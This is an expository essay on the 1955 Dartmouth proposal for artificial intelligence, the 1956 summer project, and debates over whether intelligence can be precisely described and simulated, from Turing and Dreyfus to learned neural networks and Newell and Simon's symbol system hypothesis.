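# The Dartmouth Proposal and Human Performance as the Measure of Machine Intelligence

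## The 1955 proposal and the summer it led to

In 1955, four American researchers proposed what is now called the Dartmouth conjecture, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it, meaning that the machine reproduces what an intelligent being does by running the description. Today the more common standard for judging machines is whether they perform as well as people across many fields. What does that standard measure, how far do machines meet it in late 2026, and would meeting it show that a machine understands anything?

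A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. It learns a task as a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections. A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason and act. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare such systems.

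In 1955 only programs and small neural networks existed. People already thought of computers as more than calculators because some program instructions told the machine to compare two stored numbers and continue at one place in the program if the first was larger and at another if it was not. It was natural to call this choosing, since the machine's next step depended on its own earlier results. *AI Turns Fifty* (Cordeschi, 2007) traces this view of computers to an explanation Claude Shannon gave in 1950.

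Shannon, one of the four who proposed the project, was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably. John McCarthy, who had the idea for the project, was an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Marvin Minsky, a Junior Fellow at Harvard, had helped build a small learning machine from artificial nerve cells in 1950 and had written a doctoral thesis on neural nets. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and had designed the company's 701 computer with another engineer. They knew one another from summer jobs. McCarthy and Minsky spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group, and McCarthy spent the summer of 1955 with Rochester at IBM. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that his time at IBM converted him to full-time work on intelligent machines.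 He had also heard of a successful summer study on some defence topic at the RAND Corporation, and thought that several people working full time on machine intelligence might make as much progress.

### The document

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work together for two months in the summer of 1956. The typescript was 17 pages plus a title page, according to the 2006 reprint in AI Magazine. The conjecture in its first paragraph covers "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Each of these, the four supposed, can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. The four proposers took this as a working assumption and planned to try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that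 only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer.

The proposal then lists seven problems, with a few lines on each, starting with automatic computers. The four argued that if a machine can do a job, a general-purpose computer can be programmed to simulate that machine. They granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". They probably underrated the hardware problem. The world had only a few hundred computers in 1956, and Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, puts their combined processing power at a fraction of one smartphone's.

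The second problem was language. The four speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture. On this view, forming a generalisation means admitting a new word together with rules about how sentences containing it imply, and follow from, other sentences. For example, someone who adopts the word "mammal" also adopts a rule that "this is a dog" implies "this is a mammal". The four added that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples, which was awkward for a project that rested on precise description. Research was further along on the third problem, neuron nets, which concerned how to arrange hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts. Several groups had done experiments and got partial results, but the four wanted more theory.

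The fourth problem, the size of a calculation, is the most mathematical. If a mechanical test can check whether a proposed answer to a problem is right, a machine can solve the problem by trying every possible answer in order. But for a lock with ten dials of ten digits, that means up to ten billion tries. Explaining what is wrong with this method requires a measure of the efficiency of a calculation. That requires a measure of the complexity of computing devices, which in turn requires a theory of the complexity of functions. Shannon and McCarthy each had some partial results.

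The remaining three are closer to hopes. The four thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself and that schemes for this deserved study. They wanted to classify the kinds of abstraction and find methods by which a machine could form abstractions from sensory data. They also guessed that creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added, and that intuition has to guide the randomness for it to be useful. They called this guess "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete".

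Each of the four then described what he planned to work on, and the plans have little in common. Shannon proposed two topics. The first applied information theory to computing. Engineers knew how to send a message reliably through a noisy channel, and he wanted to know how much redundancy it takes to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The second was a series of mathematical environments, each paired with a model brain adapted to it. He would start with environments that were simple and indifferent to the brain, and work up in easy stages towards chess, music and theorem proving.

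Rochester wanted a machine that shows originality. He started from the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that thinking consists of building little engines in the brain that simulate the world and so predict it. The engine predicts correctly for a familiar problem, and the person acts, but it is slightly wrong for a problem no one has solved, and the person has to try modifications until one works. Rochester thought the modifications should be partly random, though he saw that crude randomness would fail, because a computer that executed a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps would soon produce chaos. He noted that an error in a computer can change the most significant digit as easily as the least, while a person who is half asleep or slightly drunk says things that almost make sense. He suggested that small errors in the brain might introduce randomness in just the right way.

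Minsky and McCarthy both started from the view that a machine that learns by trial and error directly on its sensory inputs and motor outputs will never get very far. Minsky proposed giving the machine an internal model of its environment. It would form abstractions of what it senses and what it does, and pair them so that it could predict the new situation an action should bring about. It could then look for solutions to a problem inside this model before trying anything in the world, and its behaviour would look "imaginative". Minsky hoped to have such a machine nearly ready for programming by the summer. This hope comes from Minsky's plan, though Hertog attributes it to McCarthy.

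McCarthy's remedy was an artificial language with some of the strengths of English. People seem to handle complicated matters by forming conjectures in words and testing them, and English has properties that the formal languages of the time lacked. Its arguments can be short, and its speakers can define any other language within it and refer to themselves and their own progress on a problem. In McCarthy's language, short English statements and arguments would have short counterparts, and it would also include notions such as physical object and event. He hoped to use it to program a machine to learn to play games well. Minsky expected the machine to form its own abstractions by interacting with an environment, whereas McCarthy meant to design the language it would think in. Shannon and Rochester, with their model brains and simulating engines, were closer to Minsky.

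### The money and the name

The proposal's budget lists six faculty salaries of $1,200, two graduate students' salaries of $700, travel and rent for eight people at about $300 each, $850 for secretarial and organisational costs, $600 for further travel and $550 for contingencies. The stated total is $13,500, but the items add up to $13,000. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's files, gives the request as $13,500 for two months and the offer as $7,500 for five weeks. In 1987 McCarthy correctly remembered receiving $7,500 but thought he had asked for $15,000. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, wrote to McCarthy on 30 November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and justified only "a modest gamble". The foundation also helped to pay for Dartmouth's anniversary conference, *What Must Remain Human?*,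 in October 2026.

The proposal also contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial intelligence", though McCarthy vaguely remembered coming across it before. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume to which Shannon gave the modest title *Automata Studies*, rejecting any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. Few of the papers they received dealt with making machines behave intelligently, as McCarthy (2006) complained in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, so he chose a blunt name for the summer project to "nail the flag to the mast". In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Bloomfield's edited book of essays, he wrote that he also chose the name to escape cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. McCarthy thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept its founder, Norbert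 Wiener, as a guru nor to have to argue with him.

These recollections date from decades later, and historians have added less personal explanations. The historian Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) describes artificial intelligence as a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support for it. The brand covered work already under way, including the neural networks of cybernetics. Kline's *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), which drew on unpublished archives, also found complex relations among the three fields in its title. The proposal supports this, since neuron nets are third on its list of problems. McCarthy's new name therefore separated the field from cybernetics more cleanly than the research did.

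### The summer of 1956

In May 1956, McCarthy gave Morison a list of eleven participants, six of whom were expected to stay for the whole period. Two of those six never came. Grace Solomonoff reconstructed the summer in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* from participants' notes, mainly those of Ray Solomonoff, who was working on how machines could learn to predict. The project ran for about eight weeks, from roughly 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty people who attended at some point, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout, and many visitors stayed a day or less. Three to about eight people came to each daily session, held on the top floor of the mathematics department.

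By McCarthy's own accounts, the plan failed. People came for short periods that did not all overlap, and "there was no real joint work". He blamed the funding, which was too small and arrived in December, when most people had already made their summer plans. But he wrote in 2006 that the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". Notes from the time support his account. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about working together on chess, but no group project followed. Ray Solomonoff wrote down the reactions. Shannon was interested but doubted that chess had much to do with the problem. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, thought checkers would do as well. Rochester would have preferred exercises from a probability textbook, and Minsky was "very much against chess" and wanted geometry.

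The summer produced no report, as McCarthy stated in 1987. Minsky had recommended Ray Solomonoff to the other organisers partly because Solomonoff filled notebooks with everyone's ideas, which might provide most of the report. After the summer, McCarthy circulated a list of people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem", which he now defined in terms of human behaviour, and promised them copies of the report.

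By McCarthy's account, only two groups had results from working programs, while he and Minsky had theories. One group was Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, whose Logic Theorist proved theorems of formal logic. It searched for a proof in a branching tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches because the full tree would be too large to search. Newell and Simon came for only a few days, yet McCarthy called them the stars of the show. They compared the program's output with records of students who manipulated the same strings of symbols by rule and were not expected to understand the logic. It is uncertain how much of that output came from a computer, because Cordeschi dates the simulation of the program by hand to December 1955 and the first proof printed by a machine to August 1956. The other results were Samuel's. His first checkers program had run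 on an IBM 701 in 1952, and he had since written one that learned. Alex Bernstein of IBM presented an unfinished chess program.

Some of the conversations still led to later work. Bernstein's talk prompted McCarthy to invent alpha-beta pruning, in which a program stops examining a move once one reply shows it to be worse than a move already considered. Bernstein was unconvinced. Minsky suggested a geometry prover that would try to prove only statements that were true in a diagram. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working prover by 1959. McCarthy took the idea of storing formulas as lists from Newell, Simon and Shaw, and it led him to the programming language Lisp in 1958. Minsky had proposed a machine that builds its own model of the world, but he dropped that plan for symbolic methods soon after the summer. He later credited Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction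 from strings of symbols with replacing his neural-network approach.

In 2006 McCarthy thought that the summer's main product had been the concept of artificial intelligence as a branch of science, and that the breakthrough he had hoped for still required new ideas. Ray Solomonoff was harsher at the time. He counted learning "how poor most thought in this field is" among the "main things of value". But he allowed that his colleagues might eventually arrive at a thinking machine simply by working on more and more interesting special problems.

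## The conjecture: precise description and simulation

McCarthy and colleagues gave no argument for the Dartmouth conjecture, but its wording suggests one with two premises:

1. Description: every feature of intelligence has a precise description in the form of a procedure.
2. Universality: a general-purpose computer can run any precisely described procedure.
3. Conclusion: a general-purpose computer can simulate every feature of intelligence.

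The conclusion follows if running a feature's description counts as simulating it. The universality premise is well supported, largely because of the mathematician Alan Turing's work. Most of the dispute over the conjecture has been about the description premise.

### What a general-purpose computer can run

Turing (1950) explained the digital computer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by starting from a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following the rules in a book and may not deviate from them. In the machine, a store replaces the clerk's paper and rule book. An executive unit does the individual operations, such as adding two numbers, and a control makes the unit follow the instructions in the right order. To make the machine do the clerk's job, "one has to ask him how it is done" and turn his answer into a table of instructions.

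Turing then argued that one such machine can do the work of all the others. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second. A lever can stop it, and a lamp lights up in one of the positions. A table with six entries gives the wheel's next position for each combination of position and lever setting. A computer that stores the table can predict the wheel's behavior by looking up one entry after another. With enough storage and speed, a computer can do the same for any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. Digital computers are themselves machines of this kind, although the number of possible states for the one at Manchester has about 50,000 digits. Any of them can therefore mimic any other, which is why Turing called them universal.

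McCarthy and colleagues remark that a computer can simulate any machine that does a job. This goes further than anything Turing had proved. In 1936 he described an abstract machine, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and he proved that a single such machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can. He and the logician Alonzo Church independently reached the Church-Turing thesis, the further claim that Turing machines can carry out every effective method. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, to reach a result in finitely many steps. Logicians accept the thesis partly because every attempt to define effective methods exactly has produced the same set of functions.

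But the thesis is about what a clerk could do by rote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* stresses, and a machine might have basic operations that no clerk could perform. Suppose a machine does each step in half the time of the step before. It finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. It could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for all programs. Nobody knows whether the laws of physics permit a machine more powerful than a Turing machine. Such machines matter to the conjecture only if the brain is one of them. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds no generally accepted argument that any essential aspect of cognition is non-computable, with the possible exception of conscious experience.

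The stopping problem also shows that "precisely described", in the description premise, has to mean described as a step-by-step method. Whether a given program ever stops is a precise question that always has an answer, yet no effective method finds the answer in every case. So a precise account of what an intelligent being achieves is not enough for the argument if it leaves out how to achieve it.

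### "In principle" and "every feature"

The phrase "in principle" sets aside limits of time and memory, so it allows even the method of trying every possible answer in order, which the four proposers wanted to exclude as inefficient. The conjecture could therefore be true without helping anyone build the machine.

The conjecture also takes features one at a time. Having a program for each feature does not guarantee that anyone can combine the programs into something intelligent. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, give the example of a person who plays chess, reasons about why the opponent has angrily left the room, and later draws on the episode when writing a novel. A chess program, a program that reasons about motives and a program that writes fiction could not do this together unless something else passed the relevant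 material from one to the next.

A defender of the conjecture can reply that whatever ties the features of intelligence together is itself a feature of intelligence, so the conjecture covers it. That is fair, but it makes progress harder to judge. Rapaport counts AI as a partial success because researchers have shown that many essential aspects of cognition are computable. If the hard part is what ties those aspects together, most of the work may remain despite many such successes.

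### Three ways to simulate a multiplication

The word "simulate" covers at least three different things, and 47 × 36 is enough to separate them.

Some mechanical desk calculators multiplied by repeated addition. To multiply 47 by 36, the operator added 47 six times, moved the carriage one place so that 47 counted as 470, added that three times, and read off 1,692. A computer can simulate the calculator itself by storing the position of every wheel and updating these numbers at each turn of the crank. It then goes through the same states as the calculator in the same order. Universality guarantees that this is possible, given the calculator's table.

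A computer can also produce the same results with nothing inside it that corresponds to a wheel. It might double 47 repeatedly, keep 4 × 47 = 188 and 32 × 47 = 1,504, and add them to get 1,692. Turing relied on this looser sense of simulation when he considered the objection that the nervous system works continuously and not in jumps. He granted that a digital computer could not predict the exact answers of a continuous calculating machine. But if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

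Modelling how a person multiplies is harder. To multiply 47 by 36, a pupil writes 282 for 47 × 6, writes 141 one place to the left for 47 × 3, and adds the rows. A program that models the pupil has to follow these steps and also make the pupil's mistakes. Forgetting to carry the 4 in 47 × 6 gives 242 and a final answer of 1,652, while forgetting to shift the second row gives 423. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* (2021) says that a theory of human learning should model, among other things, the systematicity and variety of human errors. It attributes machine learning's failure to produce good theories of this kind to a focus on replicating only human performance. One of Turing's sample dialogues contains an error of this kind. The answer given to 34957 + 70764, after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low, as it would be if someone forgot to carry from the tens column.

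Results alone do not show which procedure produced them. Many algorithms can sort a list, as van Rooij and colleagues note, and all of them produce the same sorted list. So a program may match people's answers perfectly and still be useless as an account of how people think.

The four proposers did not state which sense they meant. Rochester thought a researcher could either find out how the brain is original and copy it, or pick a class of problems that require originality and write a program to solve them. He expected either approach to succeed eventually, and had mostly tried to copy the brain. If the aim is to model people, the description premise must cover the procedure they actually use, but any procedure will do if the aim is only to match their results. Whether a machine that simulates a mind in any of these senses also has one is a separate dispute.

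### What people cannot put into words

Turing's recipe of asking the clerk how the work is done succeeds because clerks follow explicit rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that much skill is different, because people know more than they can tell. They can pick out a familiar face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side on which they are starting to fall. For a given tilt, the sharpness of the curve must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

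Polanyi's point means that programmers cannot in general get their rules by interviewing people. It does not refute the description premise, because the cyclist's rule precisely describes something cyclists do but cannot describe. Turing had already distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are ones a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature that apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing agreed that no set of rules of conduct seems to cover every case, because a fault might make the red and green lights come on together, and any rule adopted for that may lead to further difficulties. But people may lack a complete set of rules of conduct and still obey a complete set of laws of behaviour.

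Failing to find such laws would not show that none exist. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict the reply to a new number. So decades of failure cannot refute the conjecture, but by the same reasoning, researchers might never find the descriptions even if they exist.

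### Dreyfus's critique

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the attack much further. RAND had recruited him to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI programme. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus thought they had shown that computers can solve specific types of problem, but had provided no evidence of insight into intelligence itself. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he questioned the conviction that a program can capture the information processing behind any cognitive performance. He traced this conviction to early successes with simple tasks, combined with a belief that harder tasks differ only in complexity.

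Dreyfus named three human forms of information processing that he thought programs leave out. The first was fringe consciousness. A chess player, for example, is dimly aware of the whole board and so can notice a weak spot without checking every piece. People also distinguish the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. Finally, they tolerate ambiguity, taking a sentence in the sense that suits the situation without first listing all its possible senses. Dreyfus distinguished four types of intelligent activity and thought that two of them depend on these abilities. He argued that significant progress on those two would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

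In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that what a rule or a fact means in a particular case depends on the context. A programmer who tries to put the context into a program has to state more rules or facts, and how these apply depends on the context again. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have bodies, purposes and a culture, so some things already matter to them before they start to reason. A driver who sees a traffic light showing red and green together might slow down and watch the other cars, without consulting a rule for broken lights. In Dreyfus's view, the background people rely on in such cases consists of skills rather than further facts, so no set of rules captures it.

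Dreyfus separated the assumption that people think by following formal rules from the assumption that formal rules can reproduce what people do, however they do it. If simulation only means matching results, the conjecture can be true even if people do not follow rules, and the regress threatens it less. A computer's wiring applies its instructions, so it needs no rule for applying them. The regress may well show that rules of the kind a driver could recite are never enough, but it does not rule out a lower-level procedure, such as one that tracks each nerve cell. If the different sort of computer that Dreyfus called for works in a way that a Turing machine can compute, an ordinary digital computer can simulate it. Dreyfus could accept this and still deny that a simulation of nerve cells describes any skill.

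Many AI researchers responded with ridicule. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, and arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against the program Mac Hack, which won. The game settled little, because Dreyfus had not said that computers would never play chess.

### McCarthy's attempt to write common sense down

McCarthy's response was more useful, because he tried to do what Dreyfus thought impossible. In the 1955 proposal, Rochester had said that programmers expect a machine to follow its rules slavishly and show no common sense. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) described an "advice taker", a program that would hold everyday facts as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. Given that a man is at his desk at home, that his car is at home too, and that he wants to be at the airport, the program should deduce that he should walk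 to the car and drive. One would improve the program by telling it more. Polanyi's observation was no obstacle, because McCarthy did not need to know how people store such facts. He only needed to state facts from which the right conclusions follow.

It proved hard to state enough facts for a precise description. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem: a logical description of an action also has to include everything the action leaves unchanged. In one example, they had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the telephone book. With n actions and m changeable facts, this can take n × m statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts might need 100,000 statements.

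McCarthy later developed circumscription, a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. Given that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies, but it withdraws this conclusion if someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that such logics fail on a simple story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. The logic could not rule out that the gun had become unloaded during the wait, because this version contains no more abnormal events than the expected one.

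Logicians can now handle the frame problem for a well-defined set of actions, but attempts to write down common sense as a whole have been less successful. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to enter common knowledge largely by hand. Over four decades it accumulated tens of millions of statements without producing a program that has an ordinary adult's common sense. This is good evidence against writing common sense down by hand, but weaker evidence against the description premise, because a description might exist in a form that no person could write.

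### Abilities that nobody wrote down

Trained neural networks may contain descriptions of that kind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, divided early AI into two schools. One used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated neurons, used statistics and took learning as its model.

Turing had favored learning partly because writing the whole program by hand would take too long. He guessed that a program able to converse like a person would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that size. He suggested instead writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He said the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

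Engineers now normally give exact instructions for training a machine without describing how it will do the task. To train a network to multiply, they might give it 47 and 36 and compare its output with 1,692. Their training program computes the error E and replaces each connection strength, or weight, w with w − η × ∂E/∂w, where ∂E/∂w is the rate at which E grows as w grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with many other pairs of numbers. These instructions are as exact as a clerk's rules for long multiplication, but they do not mention carrying or shifting a row. If the trained network can multiply numbers that were not among its examples, it uses a procedure that no engineer wrote. The engineers can print out every weight and still not know what the procedure is, although researchers who study the internal workings of networks can sometimes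 find it.

One can argue that such systems support the conjecture. Together, the weights and the code that runs them completely describe what the system computes. The description is so precise that anyone who has the files can run the system on another computer, and a clerk with enough paper and time could work through the computation by hand. If the system translates, then a computer is running a precise description of something that translates. The conjecture, as worded, does not require that a person wrote the description or can understand it. Turing also wanted to allow for machines whose operation their builders cannot satisfactorily describe.

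One can also argue that learning bypasses the conjecture. The phrase "so precisely described" suggests that the description comes first and makes the machine possible, but training produces the network and its description, the weights, at the same time. The weights also describe the system only as a whole, and a reader cannot learn from them what translating consists of. If they count as a description of translation, so does a list of every particle in a translator's brain, together with the laws of physics. The description premise would then hold for digestion as much as for intelligence, as long as a computer can simulate the physics.

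The conjecture can be read as a claim that precise descriptions of intelligence exist, or as a plan of research. Learned systems support the claim for whatever features of intelligence they really have. The plan was to analyse each feature and then program it. This mostly failed for language and common sense, where learning replaced it. But the 1955 conjecture begins with "every aspect of learning", and researchers did describe one kind of learning exactly before machines did it. It is less clear whether people learn that way. *The New Associationism* (2026), which treats deep learning as a possible model of human learning, concedes that current systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation, and fail in ways that people do not.

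Learned systems also settle part of the argument with Dreyfus. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, lists the four areas in which Dreyfus saw AI stagnate as game playing, problem solving, language translation and pattern recognition. In Wollowski's judgement, neural networks outperformed people at games, translation and pattern recognition by 2024. Nobody gave the networks a full set of rules for these skills, which fits Dreyfus's view of skill. But they run on ordinary digital computers, whereas Dreyfus expected progress to require an entirely different kind of computer.

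### Is learning from human data too hard?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept, at least for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation, but they deny that engineers can reproduce it by having machines learn from data. They claim to prove that this task is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast as situations become more complex that nobody could ever supply them.

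They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw error-free samples from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation s and something a person might do in it, and can use any learning method, present or future. A string of up to n zeros and ones encodes each situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

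Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. If a person might do two of ten possible things, the fraction is one in five. The last term, ε(n), is the margin over guessing, which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same condition.

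The proof uses a puzzle that has no special connection with people. Someone receives samples, each made up of a string of n bits and one further bit, and is promised that either some short and efficient program always predicts the further bit from the string, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is the case is NP-hard, so on standard assumptions no fast method exists. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, it could run the method several times on the puzzle's samples, test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best one. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, the bit is predictable, and otherwise it is not. This would solve the puzzle quickly, so on the same assumptions Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

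Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations no matter how human it appears. They add that building the system in parts would not help. If engineers could quickly model each part and quickly join the models, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The problem statement defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof lets D be any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples, including the puzzle's. A method might learn well from human behaviour and still fail on the puzzle, in which case the puzzle's difficulty is irrelevant. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves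 follow the rules of chess. Nobody has shown that human behaviour naturally contains patterns that defeat learning, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is practically impossible to reverse.

Guerzhoy also observed that the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a benchmark on which neural networks succeed. It would even rule out learning to sort images into dark and bright by average brightness, which is easy.

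This objection succeeds because, without the link to human behaviour, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn from every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, but practical methods do not have to learn everything. Convolutional networks, for example, are easier to train on photographs because their structure suits natural images. A repaired proof would need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, and it would probably have to show that no such built-in structure makes that behaviour learnable.

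Language models also make it hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. Text is a record of human behaviour, and language models predict the next word far better than chance. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows with n. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved artificial general intelligence to be inevitable.

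## How human ability became the field's aim

The Dartmouth conjecture is that intelligence can be described, but it sets no level of ability for a machine to reach. McCarthy loosely set one in a mailing list he sent out after the summer of 1956, where he defined the artificial intelligence problem as "making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent" if a human behaved that way. Some copies of the 1955 proposal include this list at the end, so later writers often quote the definition as though the four proposers had written it as part of the proposal.

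McCarthy's definition is a behavioural criterion: it tests what a system does, regardless of how. It requires no description of intelligence, so a machine that behaved intelligently would meet it even if the engineer who stumbled on the machine could not explain how it worked. A complete description of human reasoning that took a computer a thousand years to run for each sentence would confirm the conjecture, but nobody would see any intelligent behaviour. Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person is also a behavioural criterion.

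McCarthy offered the definition only "for the present purpose", which was to let people on the list know who wanted documents on the subject. It probably doesn't signal a change of doctrine. But the idea lasted, and in 1968 Minsky defined artificial intelligence in much the same way, as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them.

Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. In 1956 people would have called someone intelligent for multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a fraction of a second, and computers could already do that. Newell and Simon tried two ways of tightening the definition, requiring a machine to reach its answers as people do and requiring many kinds of intelligent behaviour from the same machine.

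### Modelling people or getting results

Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than 200 of the book's theorems, including all of those 52, in under three minutes of computing time. Wang used a mechanical procedure that settles every statement of this kind, and he thought little of the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb. His program got far better results, but Newell and Simon wanted to know how people find proofs, and people do not use a procedure like Wang's.

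They took this further in the General Problem Solver, which they began with Shaw in 1957. The program compares its current state with its goal, picks a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. Suppose it starts with the formula "R and (if not-P then Q)" and the goal is "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order, so it swaps them. The first half now has an "if" where the goal has an "or", so it applies a rule that turns "if not-P then Q" into "P or Q". Swapping P and Q completes the proof. If an operation does not fit the formula, the program sets a new goal of changing the formula until the operation fits.

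Newell and Simon recalled in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that many of these mechanisms came from recordings of people who thought aloud as they solved problems. They also compared the program's steps with one student's words, line by line. The program matched the student in many places, but he considered two forms of one rule together, while the program considered them one at a time. At one point he also went back to correct an earlier step, which the program could not do. The comparison was weak evidence about human thought in general, since it came from a few people working on puzzles.

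The General Problem Solver was also meant to handle many kinds of problem. By the end of the 1960s researchers had given it eleven, from integration in calculus to getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. Each time, someone had to tell the program what the possible situations and operations were, and which operations reduced which differences between the current situation and the goal. Working this out is much of the difficulty of a new problem. Newell and Simon conceded in 1976 that how a system could do this for itself was still "very much on the frontier" of research.

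Other researchers were content with results, however a machine reached them. McCarthy wrote in *What is AI?* that the field does not have to confine itself to methods that biologists can observe. But he answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures to call intelligent. The conjecture had implied that such an account was possible. Without one, researchers who no longer cared how people think still had to refer to people to explain what they were trying to build.

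### "General intelligent action"

Newell and Simon thought they had the beginnings of such an account. In 1976 they proposed that a physical symbol system, as they called it, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern, such as a pattern of charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. In a chess program, for example, some expression designates the white queen, because the program's choice of moves depends on where the queen is. Expressions can also designate processes, which the system can then carry out.

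They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, people included, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. "General intelligent action" meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". This required the system to act in a way that served its own ends and suited the circumstances in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

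Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is bolder than the Dartmouth conjecture because it holds that intelligence consists of processes that work on symbols, whereas McCarthy and colleagues did not commit to any particular kind of description. Newell and Simon treated this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the germ theory of disease. They cited programs that could do a steadily growing range of tasks as evidence that symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence, and the success of symbolic models of human problem solving as evidence that it is necessary. They also counted the lack of equally specific rival theories as evidence.

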